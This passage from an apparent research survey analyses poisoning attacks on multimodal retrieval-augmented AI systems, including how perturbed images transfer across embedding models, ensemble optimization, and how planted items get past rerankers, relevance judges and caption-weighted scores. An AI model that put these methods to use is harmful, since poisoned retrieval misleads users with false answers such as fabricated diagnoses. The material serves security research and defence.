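Some attacks on image-text models transfer much better than the poisoned images do, but most of them have a different goal. They start with an image that is the correct match for some text and try to make the model miss it. For a query q whose correct image the attacker has changed to I′, this succeeds if

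S(q, I′) < S(q, D) for at least one other item D

Poisoning has to meet the much stricter retrieval condition given earlier: to rank first, the planted image must outscore every other item.

In an invented example, a transferred perturbation can change any image's score by up to 0.05 under the held-out model. The correct image scores 0.31 and the runner-up 0.28, so lowering the correct image's score to 0.26 puts the runner-up first and the search fails. The same change raises an unrelated planted image only from 0.12 to 0.17, which is still too low for it to rank first.

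A larger collection makes poisoning harder, but it makes pushing easier, because each added item might overtake the weakened correct match.

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks*, report some of the highest transfer rates for pushing. They perturb photographs from the Flickr30K collection and change one word in the captions. Leaving out the random transformations and the altered captions, the image part of their objective raises

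− Σ cos(f_I(I′), f_T(t⁺)) + Σ cos(f_I(I′), f_T(t⁻))

where the t⁺ are the image's own captions and the t⁻ are captions of other images. The second sum does pull, but towards many wrong captions at once, and any of them will do. An attack counts as a success when the model's top result is wrong.

The team used four models in turn as the surrogate: CLIP with a transformer image encoder, CLIP with a convolutional image encoder, and ALBEF and TCL, which were trained differently. The table gives the average success on the three models not used as the surrogate.

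| Surrogate | Average success on the other three models |
|---|---|
| CLIP, transformer | 56.2% |
| CLIP, convolutional | 47.5% |
| ALBEF | 71.1% |
| TCL | 68.5% |

The attack transferred better from ALBEF to the transformer CLIP than in the other direction. It succeeded in 62.3% of searches for a caption and 69.9% of searches for an image, compared with 32.0% and 49.9% from CLIP to ALBEF.

These averages also depend on the changed captions. Shen and colleagues tested each half of the attack separately when transferring it from the transformer version of CLIP to TCL. The full attack succeeded in 33.8% of caption searches and 53.0% of image searches. With only the image perturbed, the rates fell to 13.9% and 18.7%. The image-only rates are the closer comparison, because someone who plants an image in a knowledge base cannot edit the user's question, but they still measure how well the attack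 pushes an image away from its matching text.

Research on image classifiers found the same difference years earlier. *Untargeted* attacks, which accept any wrong label, transfer easily, while *targeted* attacks, which aim for a label the attacker chose, rarely produce that label on another model. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) credits this result to a 2017 study led by Yanpei Liu. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020) suggests that this happens because models represent the classes similarly but arrange them differently in the output space, so a perturbation that moves an image towards a chosen class in one model may move it elsewhere in another. Poisoning for a chosen query resembles the targeted case, except that the poisoned image competes with everything else in the collection instead of a fixed list of labels.

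### Do similar models share their weaknesses?

There is a reasonable argument that poisoned images ought to transfer anyway, and increasingly so as models improve:

1. Strong models come to represent ordinary images in similar ways.
2. Models that represent ordinary images similarly also respond similarly to perturbed ones.
3. A perturbation that raises an image's similarity to a query under the surrogate therefore raises it under the held-out model.
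4. The rise is large enough to bring the image into the top k.

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Huh, Cheung and colleagues argue that neural networks' representations are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, and that as vision and language models grow, they measure the distance between items in increasingly similar ways. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming but notes that researchers do not agree on what the models are converging to.

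*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger and colleagues, 2026) is the main critique of the hypothesis. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), it found that model size and the way researchers combine scores across layers can inflate measured similarity between models. After a correction based on random permutations, the upward trend in similarity largely disappeared from measures of overall geometry but survived in measures of whether two models pick the same nearest neighbours for an item. The models agreed on which items were close but not on how close. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that the correction may have removed the global trend, so whether that trend is real remains an open question.

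Shared design can also make models look alike. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models, found that untrained networks scored 0.864 on a standard similarity measure and trained ones only 0.612. A high score therefore does not necessarily mean that two models have learned the same features.

This criticism barely weakens the argument about poisoning, because a search result is a list of nearest neighbours, and agreement on neighbours is the part of the hypothesis that has held up best. The argument is weakest where it extends from ordinary images to perturbed ones.

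A toy example shows how that step can fail. Let x be a feature that varies among ordinary images, and y a faint pixel pattern that is zero in all of them. Model A scores an image as x + 10y and model B as x. The two models give identical scores to any ordinary image, so comparing their neighbours on those images would reveal no difference. An attacker who can change x and y by at most 0.03 each can raise the score under A by 0.33, of which 0.30 comes from y, but the same change raises the score under B by only 0.03. Optimizing against a surrogate gets most of its gain from the features the surrogate is most sensitive to, and the held-out model may not be sensitive to them.

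Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, help to rule out a tempting alternative, that perturbations fail because each model uses its own coordinates. They consider a network that computes w · φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal vector for an input x, and a second network that transforms the vector by an invertible matrix Q and compensates for it in the final step:

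φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x), w̃ = Qᵀw

The outputs are identical for every input, so any change to the input transfers perfectly. Only a change added directly to the internal vector loses most of its effect. If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions, such a change keeps on average about √(2/(πH)) of its effect, or 3.5% for 512 dimensions, and the remaining effect may be reversed. A planted image changes the input, so it would keep its rank if two embedding models differed only by the same rotation of their text and image vectors, because every cosine similarity would stay the same.

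The proof assumes that the two networks agree on all inputs, but two real embedding models may not. In the same paper, Gupta and colleagues also ran a test without that assumption, using ten image classifiers that differed only in their random seed. Perturbations optimized on some of the classifiers to produce a chosen class worked about as well, or slightly less well, on the others. So near-identical models that agree on ordinary images can also agree on perturbed ones, at least when the perturbation has to reach one of only ten classes.

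Comparing two models' gradients shows how similarly they respond to small changes in the input. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) made this comparison for image classifiers and found that transfer correlated strongly with gradient similarity and with the smoothness of the surrogate, meaning how gradually its output changes with the input. Together, these two properties predicted transfer success almost as well as all four factors in the study. Gradient similarity is the same in both directions, so it cannot by itself explain the kind of asymmetric transfer that Shen and colleagues observed. Smoothness may help explain it because it depends only on the surrogate. The target's fragility could also contribute.

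### Which explanations have been tested

Ju and colleagues attribute their 3% hit rate to differences in features, geometry and score distributions between embedding models. They offer this as the likely cause and do not test it. More specific explanations have some evidence behind them, mostly from other kinds of attack:

| Possible cause of failure | Tests with poisoned images | Tests with other attacks |
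|---|---|---|
| Different gradients | None in the studies above | Strong correlation in classifiers |
| Different training data | One pair of models, no matched control | Suggestive |
| Different architecture | Never varied alone | Related classifiers transfer better |
| Different input resolution | Resizing, with the model unchanged | Random resizing and cropping help |
| Too small a margin over clean items | Margin required but not varied | Stronger perturbations did not help |

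Training data could explain the loss of rank if models learn faint patterns that help with prediction but mean nothing to people. Models trained on the same data would then learn many of the same patterns and share the resulting weaknesses. Shen and colleagues' results fit this account. Their attack transferred best from the transformer CLIP to the convolutional CLIP, with success rates of 83.5% and 84.7%. OpenAI trained both on the same image-text pairs with the same objective, but their image encoders have very different designs. The result does not separate the effect of the data from that of the objective, and the models' similar text encoders may have helped the changed captions transfer. In the earlier test from CLIP to OpenCLIP, the design stayed the same but the data changed, and the perturbation lost much of its effect. Without a comparison between two models of that design trained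 on the same data, it is impossible to tell how much of the loss the data caused.

Architecture affects transfer, at least in classifiers. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that perturbations transfer well between closely related models, such as two sizes of DenseNet, but cautions that an attacker who does not know the target cannot count on such a match. It also found that surrogates trained to resist attacks produce more transferable perturbations. In the toy example, such a surrogate would have learned to ignore y, so the attacker could only exploit x, which both models use.

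Resolution could matter because embedding models resize images, and shrinking an image blends neighbouring pixels, which can average out a fine pattern. In Ju and colleagues' tests, the SigLIP model takes images 384 pixels wide and the smaller CLIP takes 224. But the loss of about a fifth in the team's earlier resizing test is far too small to explain a 3% hit rate, although the models' own resizing may be harsher. Shen and colleagues found that random resizing, cropping, shifting and noise during optimization roughly doubled the transfer of image-only attacks, from 5.3% to 11.6% for caption searches and from 9.1% to 16.6% for image searches. They did not report the effect of resizing alone.

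A larger score margin under the surrogate helps an image transfer only if the margin comes from changes that also raise the image's score under the held-out model. Ju and colleagues required their images to beat the best clean record by a set margin, and nearly all of the images still failed under other models. In the toy example, raising y further would increase the lead under A without limit and add nothing under B. In the classifier experiments of Gupta and colleagues, larger perturbations likewise made the attack stronger on the surrogate but did not improve transfer.

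## Optimizing one image against several embedding models

An attacker who does not know which embedding model a system uses can optimize an image on several models at once, in the hope that the deployed model is among them or that the image transfers to it anyway. Shereen and colleagues tested both cases with planted document pages. Pages aimed at a single query ranked well under some models in the ensemble, but none reached the top five under a held-out model. Ensembles have transferred better in two related attacks, one on text passages and one on the images that users submit as queries. Both tasks are easier than getting a perturbed image of an unrelated subject retrieved.

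### The ensemble objective

Let the ensemble contain m embedding models E₁, …, E_m, each with its own similarity score Sᵢ. For a single target query q, the retrieval loss under model i is the negative of the image's score, and the ensemble loss is the average over the models:

Lᵢ(I) = −Sᵢ(Eᵢ(q), Eᵢ(I))

L(I) = (1/m) Σᵢ Lᵢ(I)

Shereen and colleagues sum the losses across embedding models instead of averaging them, but the same image minimizes both. Each model's loss also includes the penalty for similarity to non-target queries, and a second sum covers the generators.

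The gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so every step is a compromise between the models. In an invented example, the attacker can adjust two values in an image, x and y. Model A's score rises by 4 per unit of x and by 3 per unit of y. Model B's score also rises by 4 per unit of x but falls by 3 per unit of y. A step of length 0.01 in the best direction for A raises A's score by 0.050 and B's by only 0.014. Averaging the two gradients cancels the y parts, so a step of the same length changes only x and raises both scores by 0.040, which is 0.010 less for A and 0.026 more for B.

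The optimization now includes a third model, C, whose score falls by 5 per unit of x and does not depend on y. The three gradients still add up to an increase in x, because 4 + 4 − 5 is positive. Each step therefore raises the scores under A and B by 0.040 and lowers the score under C by 0.050. The average loss improves while the image becomes harder to retrieve under C. The image must meet the retrieval condition under whichever model the system uses, which a good average does not guarantee.

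The scale of the scores matters too. Doubling all of C's scores changes no ranking under C, but it changes C's contribution to the sum from −5 to −10. The best step for the ensemble then lowers x, which reduces the image's score under both A and B.

### Covering the members and reaching a held-out model

An image that works against every embedding model it was optimized against helps an attacker who included the deployed model in that set, but this is not transfer. Transfer to a held-out model would be a greater threat, because the attacker could succeed without optimizing against the deployed model.

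A simplified calculation shows that adding models can hurt one aim and help the other. Suppose that every model's gradient has length 1 and that any two gradients, including the held-out model's, have a cosine similarity of c. A step along the average gradient then achieves the following share of the gain that a step made for one model alone would achieve on that model:

on a member: √((1 + (m − 1)c) / m)

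on a held-out model: c√m / √(1 + (m − 1)c)

With c set to 0.1, an invented value, the shares are:

| Models in the ensemble | Gain on each member | Gain on a held-out model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% |
| 2 | 74% | 13% |
| 3 | 63% | 16% |
| 10 | 44% | 23% |

Both shares approach √c, or about 32%, as the ensemble grows. The gain on each member drops quickly at first, while the gain on a held-out model rises slowly. If c is zero, the gain on a held-out model is zero however many surrogates the attacker adds.

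The calculation covers one small step and assumes all models are equally similar, which real models are not. It does explain that an ensemble might help because directions that many models share add up, while directions that only one model responds to partly cancel. How much this helps depends on c, which none of the poisoning studies measured.

### Pages optimized on two or three models

Shereen and colleagues released three versions of their paper in 2025 and changed the ensemble tests between versions. An earlier version compared an ensemble of CLIP-L and GME with one that also contained ColPali. Both ensembles included the same two generators. The November revision used three generators and apparently all three embedding models. The table gives the share of target queries for which the page ranked first, with the top-five share in brackets.

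| Page | Ensemble | CLIP-L | GME | ColPali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One query | CLIP-L and GME, earlier version | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) | Not in the ensemble |
| One query | All three, earlier version | 100% (100%) | 0% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
| One query | All three, revised version | 100% (100%) | 0% (20%) | 40% (60%) |
| Universal | CLIP-L and GME, earlier version | 90% (100%) | 0% (25%) | Not in the ensemble |
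| Universal | All three, earlier version | 25% (70%) | 0% (5%) | 0% (0%) |
| Universal | All three, revised version | 7% (33%) | 0% (4%) | 0% (1%) |

These rates are all for members of the ensemble, not for held-out models.

In the earlier version, optimizing on CLIP-L and GME together weakened the attack only slightly. Universal pages optimized on CLIP-L alone ranked first for every test query, compared with 90% under joint optimization. Pages optimized on GME alone reached the top five for 25% and 35% of queries, compared with 25% under joint optimization. Adding ColPali weakened the attack much more. The universal page's first-place rate under CLIP-L fell from 90% to 25%, and the page aimed at one query lost first place under GME, though it stayed in the top five.

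The size of the ensemble may not fully explain the drop. ColPali's MaxSim score sums over query tokens, so it can reach 15 for a 15-token query, while the cosine similarity used for CLIP-L and GME never exceeds 1. The published loss is a plain sum over the models. Unless the team rescaled the scores, ColPali probably had the most influence on each step, like model C after its scores were doubled. This did not help the universal page, because ColPali resists universal pages even when it is the only model under attack. A test with just CLIP-L and ColPali would help show whether ColPali itself or the number of models caused the drop, but the published results do not include that pair.

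The earlier figures also rest on very little data. The universal rates are all multiples of 5%, which is consistent with testing one page on 20 queries. The drop from 90% to 25% would then be from 18 queries to five. The single-query rates are all 0% or 100%, which suggests they come from one page and one query.

The attack did worse in the revised version, which used five starting pages. Under GME, only one of the five reached the top five results, so the earlier page that ranked that high was probably not typical. The third generator may also have made the task harder, since the same perturbation had to mislead one more model.

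Even so, an ensemble can help an attacker who can plant only one page and knows that the system uses one of the three models. If each model is equally likely, a page aimed at one query and optimized on all three ranks first 47% of the time and reaches the top five 60% of the time. A page optimized on just one of the models, picked at random, would rank first about 25% of the time and reach the top five about 33% of the time. These estimates are a third of the full-access averages given earlier (76% and 98%), assuming that a wrong guess never succeeds.

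The single ensemble page loses its advantage if the attacker can plant three pages, one for each model. The page made for the deployed model then performs as it would with full access, and the other two are not retrieved. The expected rates are about 76% and 98%, well above those of the ensemble page. The comparison therefore depends heavily on how many items one person can add.

Even with one universal page, optimizing against the ensemble greatly reduced performance under CLIP-L and gained almost nothing under the other two models. The ensemble page ranked first under CLIP-L for 7% of queries, compared with 90% to 98% for a page optimized on CLIP-L alone.

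### The held-out test for planted pages

The revised 2026 journal version of Shereen and colleagues' paper also tests ensembles of surrogate models that exclude the deployed models. The planted page reached the top five for 0% of target queries, whether it was aimed at one query or universal. Single surrogates had also scored 0%, so adding more brought no measurable improvement.

The test could hardly have shown a large improvement from optimizing against several models, because the study has only three embedding models and an ensemble that leaves one out contains at most two. In the simplified calculation, going from one surrogate to two raises the gain on a held-out model from 10% to 13%. The three models are also quite different, which probably makes c small.

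The small number of trials also limits the conclusion. If the team held out each embedding model in turn and used five starting pages, it ran 15 trials of pages aimed at one query. Zero successes in 15 independent trials would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as high as 18%. These trials are not fully independent, because they appear to share a single target query. The result is good evidence that a small ensemble does not make transfer reliable, but it does not rule out transfer from a larger or better-matched ensemble.

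This is the only held-out test of an ensemble among the five main poisoning studies. Ha et al. and Ju et al. also ran held-out tests, but used a single surrogate for each image.

### Perturbed X-rays as queries

An attack on a medical system gave more encouraging results for ensembles. *Medusa* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) perturbs the image a user submits and leaves the knowledge base untouched. The target system receives a chest X-ray, retrieves five written reports, and passes them to a generator that writes a new report. The attacker wants a healthy patient's X-ray to produce a diagnosis of pneumonia.

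The surrogates were three medical image-text models and a general-purpose CLIP model. The team tested the attack on three other medical models, PMC-CLIP, MONET and BiomedCLIP, which differ from the medical surrogates in architecture and fine-tuning data. For each surrogate, the loss falls as the X-ray's vector moves towards a set of false reports and away from the true one. The full objective averages these losses and adds a penalty:

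L = (1/m) Σⱼ Lⱼ + λ (1/m) Σⱼ ‖gⱼ − ḡ‖²

Here gⱼ is the gradient of surrogate j's loss with respect to the image's vector in that surrogate, ḡ is the average of these gradients, and λ is the penalty's weight. The penalty is meant to favour perturbations that affect all the surrogates in the same way. The optimization also alternates between two groups of surrogates, improving the perturbation on one and then refining it on the other. The paper calls the second group "held-out", although the attacker uses its gradients.

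The team adapted two existing ensemble methods to the task, ENS (a plain ensemble) and SVRE, and compared Medusa with them. Each attack used 100 X-rays that the system had classified as normal, and it succeeded if the final report diagnosed pneumonia. The table shows the results with LLaVA-Med as the generator and pixel changes limited to about 3% of the brightness range.

| Attack | PMC-CLIP | MONET | BiomedCLIP |
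|---|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 96% | 2% | 31% |
| SVRE | 93% | 2% | 27% |
| Medusa | 98% | 63% | 66% |

The plain ensemble almost always succeeded against one unseen model and almost never against another, and its 43% average across the three unseen models is not representative of any of them. A claim that an ensemble transfers to unseen models therefore means little without separate results for each model.

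Allowing larger pixel changes did not make the plain ensemble effective. Its success rate against MONET stayed between 2% and 4% as the limit on those changes rose from under 1% of the brightness range to over 12%. Medusa's success rate rose from 14% to 87% over the same range, though not at every step. The pattern was similar for a second diagnosis, edema, where at the 3% limit the plain ensemble reached 5% against MONET and Medusa reached 52%.

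It is unclear whether the disagreement penalty explains Medusa's advantage. The penalty subtracts one model's gradient from another's, although the two belong to different vector spaces. Rotating all of one model's text and image vectors would therefore change the penalty but no search result, so the penalty does not directly measure whether the surrogates favor the same pixel changes. The alternating optimization could account for much of the advantage. These comparisons are also between different kinds of ensemble, so they do not show how much any ensemble gains over a single surrogate.

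The retrieval task is much easier than poisoning. The knowledge base for pneumonia holds 1,000 pneumonia reports and 1,000 normal ones, so half of the reports suit the attacker. The perturbed X-ray only has to be closer to one large group of reports than to the other.

The percentages in the table also combine retrieval with generation. Shang and colleagues separately counted the pneumonia reports among those retrieved, and Medusa again did better than the other two methods, though the three differed little on PMC-CLIP. These results show that pixel changes optimized on an ensemble can steer retrieval by an unseen embedding model towards a broad topic, which is a much weaker effect than ranking first for a chosen query.

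### Text written for three embedding models

The clearest benefit from an ensemble comes from an attack on text-only RAG. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Confundo*, trained a small language model to write short false passages that an attacker can hide in longer documents. Part of the training reward is the average similarity between the passage p and the target question q over three embedding models:

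R(p, q) = (1/3) Σᵢ cos(Eᵢ(p), Eᵢ(q))

This is the ensemble objective applied to a passage instead of an image, with a reward instead of a loss. The reward also favours passages that share words with the question, lead the generator to give the attacker's answer, still work when the user rephrases the question, and read fluently.

The team then tested the passages on three retrieval methods outside the ensemble: the embedding model E5, the word-matching method BM25, and an open-source hybrid engine. Training with one embedding model mainly raised the attack's success on systems that used that model, while training with all three raised it on all three and on the methods outside the ensemble. The passages' retrieval rates were nearly perfect throughout.

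E5 provides the clearest evidence of transfer to a held-out retriever. BM25 ranks passages by the words they share with the query, and the training reward included the word-frequency part of BM25's formula, so BM25 was not fully held out. The hybrid engine may have benefited from the same reward if it also matches words.

The result may not carry over to perturbed images, partly because a fluent passage is an ordinary input, and embedding models probably agree more about ordinary inputs than about perturbed ones.

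The passages are also much easier to retrieve to begin with. When Hu and colleagues removed the retrieval part of the reward, the system still retrieved 66% of the passages, compared with 100% for the complete method. A passage that states a false answer to a question is already about that question, whereas the photographs that Ju and colleagues perturbed were unrelated to the query. A fairer comparison would start with on-topic images, like those Ha and colleagues generated.

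A faint pixel pattern has no direct counterpart to word overlap. An image can contain readable words, but then the payload is visible and no hidden perturbation is needed. The search also differs, because Confundo's training uses only the embedding models' scores, while an image attack follows their gradients and can exploit weaknesses specific to a single model. Using only scores may make Confundo's passages less likely to overfit to the surrogates, although the paper did not test that explanation.

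### Closed embedding models and missing tests

Researchers studied attacks across embedding models before most work on image poisoning appeared. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) showed that an attacker can perturb an image or a sound so that its vector lies close to that of a chosen input in another medium, such as text. The study used the open models ImageBind and AudioCLIP to mislead image generation, text generation, classification and audio retrieval. It also examined transfer between embeddings and attacked Titan, a closed Amazon embedding model, with a black-box version of the method.

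The attack on Titan shows that attackers can manipulate a model in this way even when its weights are secret. It does not show that a model the attacker has never used would retrieve an image optimized on an ensemble from a knowledge base, because black-box methods can use the target model's outputs, which a test of pure transfer does not allow.

No published test appears to have optimized planted photographs or generated pictures against several embedding models and then searched with a model outside that set. Ju and colleagues list attacks without access to the embedding model as future work. The document-page result is therefore the only direct measurement, and it covers small ensembles, dissimilar models and irrelevant starting pages. Nobody has measured how much a larger ensemble would help an on-topic picture transfer, or whether including a model closely related to the deployed one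 would be enough.

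## Rerankers, captions and combined image-text scores

A planted image that ranks near the top of a search can still fail if a second model re-scores the results or if the text stored with the image lowers its rank. In tests by Ha and colleagues, reranking removed most of the advantage of a perturbation, but a plausible image with no perturbation did better with a reranker than without one. Ju and colleagues did not test their perturbed photographs with a reranker, but the photographs' success depended heavily on how much weight the search gave to captions.

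### How a reranker scores an image

Unlike an embedding model, a *pointwise* reranker processes the query together with one candidate at a time, a distinction that *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) draws for text systems. In the system that Ha and colleagues attacked, the score is the probability that a vision-language model calls a candidate relevant by answering "Yes". With Q for the question, I for the candidate image and T for its caption, which the model receives only in some tests:

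s(Q, I, T) = P("Yes" | Q, I, T) = exp(z_Yes) / Σᵥ exp(zᵥ)

Here zᵥ is the model's raw score for token v, and the sum runs over its whole vocabulary.

A perturbation optimized on CLIP raises the cosine between one vector for the image and one for the question, which the reranker doesn't compute. LLaVA, for example, turns an image into hundreds of vectors, one for each small patch, and its later layers combine these with the words of the question before the model produces an answer. A pixel pattern can move CLIP's image vector a long way without making the patches look more like an answer to the question.

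### What remains of the perturbation's advantage

The best evidence comes from the MMQA questions, with CLIP as the embedding model. Ha and colleagues planted the same generated images with and without the perturbation and measured how often the planted image was the only record passed to the generator.

| Reranker | No perturbation | With perturbation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0% | 88.8% | 52.8 points |
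| LLaVA, images only | 43.2% | 60.8% | 17.6 points |
| LLaVA, images and captions | 55.2% | 74.4% | 19.2 points |
| Qwen-VL-Chat, images only | 49.6% | 52.0% | 2.4 points |

With 125 questions in the set, the last difference is only three questions.

Reranking helps the unperturbed pictures because they no longer have to rank first under CLIP. They only have to reach CLIP's top five and then rank first under the reranker. CLIP ranked 45 of the unperturbed pictures first, while LLaVA ranked 69 first when it also received the captions, so at least 24 of those 69 must have been second to fifth under CLIP.

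The wider search could add little for the perturbed pictures, because 111 of them already ranked first. When LLaVA evaluated the images alone, it kept at most 76 of those 111, so it selected a record with a lower CLIP score for at least 35 questions.

The two rerankers received the same candidates in the image-only tests, but Qwen-VL-Chat kept eight more of the unperturbed pictures than LLaVA and 11 fewer of the perturbed ones. A difference in strictness alone does not explain this. Part of the perturbation may carry over to LLaVA, whose image encoder is itself a CLIP model, while Qwen-VL-Chat's encoder comes from OpenCLIP. Alternatively, Qwen-VL-Chat may be better at rejecting the generated pictures that suit their questions least, which are also the ones that would not have become candidates without a perturbation. Counting how many unperturbed pictures reached the top five would help separate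 these explanations.

Under either explanation, the perturbation has most of its effect before the reranker, and a picture gets past the reranker mainly because of its subject. A generated picture of the right object with one wrong detail is still relevant to the question, and the reranker is instructed to assess relevance, not accuracy. An attacker with no surrogate model who just planted a convincing picture would have done almost as well against Qwen-VL-Chat as one with full access to CLIP.

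That conclusion may depend on MMQA's small knowledge base of 229 clean records. In a much larger one, fewer unperturbed pictures would become candidates, so the perturbation would matter more if it worked on the deployed embedding model.

The attacker's caption also helps. Letting LLaVA see captions raised the hit rate by 12.0 points for unperturbed images and 13.6 points for perturbed ones. The 13.6-point gain recovers almost half of the 28 points that perturbed images lost to image-only reranking, with text that took no optimization. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) uses the same two question sets and poisons only the text attached to images.

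### When every candidate is planted

A reranker can only choose among the candidates it receives. If an attacker plants n items that each outscore every clean record, a search that fetches k candidates has room for

max(0, k − n)

clean ones. In the globalized attack described earlier, the attacker plants five noise images, and the system fetches five candidates. When all five noise images rank at the top, no clean record remains. The reranker might assign every one of them a tiny probability of "Yes", but the system passes on the highest-scoring candidate however low its score is. The middle factor in the chain of probabilities, the chance of surviving the reranker, is then 1 for any reranker.

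Fetching 20 candidates would leave 15 places for clean records, so the attacker would have to plant 20 items to exclude them all. The system could also discard candidates below a minimum probability of "Yes" and answer without evidence if none remained. Noise images could then no longer be selected merely because there were no other candidates. They would still have displaced the useful records, so the system would lose the benefit of retrieval for that question.

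Ha and colleagues report that a single planted global item can be enough to reduce accuracy to 0%, but in a system with a reranker, that item must also outrank four clean candidates. Its caption, which in the globalized attack claims that the record is relevant to all questions, can help if the reranker receives text as well as images. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) studies instructions of this kind hidden in text documents. In its summary of earlier work, such instructions influenced rankers built on Qwen3, LLaMA-3.3-70B and GPT-4.1-mini, and larger models seemed more susceptible than smaller ones.

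Planted items must also rank at the top to crowd out the clean records, and noise images are unlikely to do that under a different embedding model.

### Images optimized to pass a relevance check

An attacker who has the reranker's weights could optimize for "Yes" directly. The closest published test on images is in an earlier version of the paper by Shereen and colleagues, who used a vision-language model as a judge to answer yes or no to whether a retrieved page can help answer the query. This is nearly the same task as reranking, but the judge's answer doesn't depend on how other pages score, so it could be used to reject a page even if no better one is available.

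The team first tested poisoned pages that it had not optimized to pass a judge. It then added one judge's verdict to the attack's loss and tested the new pages on that judge and on the other. The judges were SmolVLM and Qwen2.5-VL, both with fewer than four billion parameters. The table gives the share of "relevant" verdicts, all of which are errors because the starting page was irrelevant to every query.

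| Judge used to optimize the page | Judge used in the test | Universal page | Page aimed at one query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | SmolVLM | 55% | 65% |
| None | Qwen2.5-VL | 0% | 0% |
| SmolVLM | SmolVLM | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | 100% | 100% |
| SmolVLM | Qwen2.5-VL | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | SmolVLM | 45% | 75% |

SmolVLM is a lenient judge, which helps any attacker. In the first row, it accepted more than half of the pages, though nobody had optimized them to fool a judge. In the last row, optimizing on Qwen2.5-VL lowered that share by ten points for the universal page and raised it by ten for the other. All the figures are multiples of 5%, so ten points may be only two queries. The comparison supports Shereen and colleagues' conclusion that nothing transfers between the judges, although the last row alone looks like partial transfer.

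The team also used each judge to check whether the answer was relevant to the query and whether it agreed with the page. Pages optimized on one judge passed the other's answer-relevance check at most 5% of the time, so a system that required pages to pass all three checks would have caught nearly all of them.

Results from two small judges and a handful of queries are not enough to show that relevance checks resist transfer in general, but they follow the same pattern as the results for embedding models.

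Attacks on text-only systems have already targeted the reranker. *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* (2026) tests poisoned passages in a system that reorders the retrieved documents. It finds that reranking can strongly reduce the success of earlier attacks, which did not account for it. The attack it proposes adds a phase of small spelling changes that influence the reranker's score. With the MiniLM reranker, these changes averaged about five characters per passage, or 1.3% of the text. A reranker may therefore stop an attack designed only for the search step, but not one designed to get past reranking as well.

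No test published in 2026 appears to have tried planted images on a dedicated multimodal reranker, a model trained specifically to rerank. Ha's team used the chat models LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat as rerankers, and dedicated models can be considerably better at the task. *Multimodal Reranking Is a System One Decision* (2026) compared several sizes of the general model Gemma 4 with a dedicated reranker of about two billion parameters. Every Gemma model ranked document pages less accurately than the dedicated one, although the 31-billion-parameter Gemma did better on natural photographs. These results come from ordinary benchmarks. A more accurate reranker should reject more irrelevant images, but there is no obvious reason it would reject a plausible false picture, and its accuracy on clean images is weak evidence of how it responds to perturbed ones.

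### Scores that combine an image with its caption

Text can also enter the score before any reranking, as it does through the summed image and caption vectors in the system that Ju and colleagues attacked. If the system gives the image a weight w and the caption the remaining 1 − w, and both vectors have length 1, the record's similarity to the query is

S(w) = (wa + (1 − w)b) / √(w² + (1 − w)² + 2w(1 − w)c)

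where a is the image's similarity to the query, b is the caption's, and c is the similarity between the image and its own caption. The attacker's pixels can raise a. As long as the caption describes the picture honestly, b stays low.

In an invented example, a planted record with a perturbed photograph has a = 0.80, b = 0.05 and c = 0.25, while the best clean record has a = b = 0.35 and c = 0.30. At equal weights, the planted record scores 0.54 and the clean one 0.43. With only a quarter of the weight on the image, the planted record falls to 0.28, while the clean one drops only to 0.41 because its picture and caption are equally relevant.

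When Ju and colleagues varied the weights without re-optimizing their images, giving more weight to captions reduced both the poison hit rate and the attack's success. It also made the system substantially worse at finding the correct evidence, so a defender cannot simply lower the image weight. Attack success peaked with 60% to 70% of the weight on the image, reaching 95.0% in the best case, and declined at 80%. The formula alone does not predict that decline. One likely reason is that the query includes a photograph, and the knowledge base holds clean photographs of the same subject, whose scores also rise when images count for more. The set of eligible queries also changes with the weights, because it includes only those that the system answers correctly with clean retrieval.

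The table compares the attack's success under the three search methods the team tested. The figures are averages over four generators and two ways of scoring answers.

| Embedding model | Images only | Image and caption, equal weight | Equal weight, four wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniIR | 88.9% | 88.9% | 58.8% |
| SigLIP | 91.0% | 68.4% | 50.2% |
| CLIP | 89.4% | 75.6% | 71.2% |

Adding captions made no difference under UniIR, cost the attacker about 14 points under CLIP and cost about 23 under SigLIP.

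Captions protect the system against images made for a single query, but they do not seem to protect it against images shared by a whole category of queries. Under UniIR, the shared images' average success rose from 28.6% when the search compared only images to 66.9% when captions counted for half. It rose from 30.7% to 41.7% under SigLIP and from 43.2% to 46.2% under CLIP. Ju and colleagues do not explain the increase. A possible reason is that a search by image alone may often find a clean photograph almost identical to the user's, and an image aimed at the average of many queries cannot get that close to any one of them. Captions would then reduce the clean record's advantage as well.

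### Captions written by the system

Who writes the caption matters as much as how heavily it is weighted. In these tests, a vision-language model describes only what is visible in each new image, in about 75 to 110 words. Ju and colleagues adapted earlier attacks to this system, but the attacks failed in two ways.

Some of the earlier attacks plant a copy of the user's query image, or a related picture, together with false text. The picture still reached the top three, but the system replaced the false text with an accurate description, leaving nothing to mislead the generator. Others start from an unrelated picture and optimize its pixels jointly with a malicious caption. Their record loses its rank when the system writes a different caption, even though the embedding model is unchanged, because the pixels were optimized for a combined score that included the original caption. The score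 margin described earlier protects the attack by Ju and colleagues from this loss of rank.

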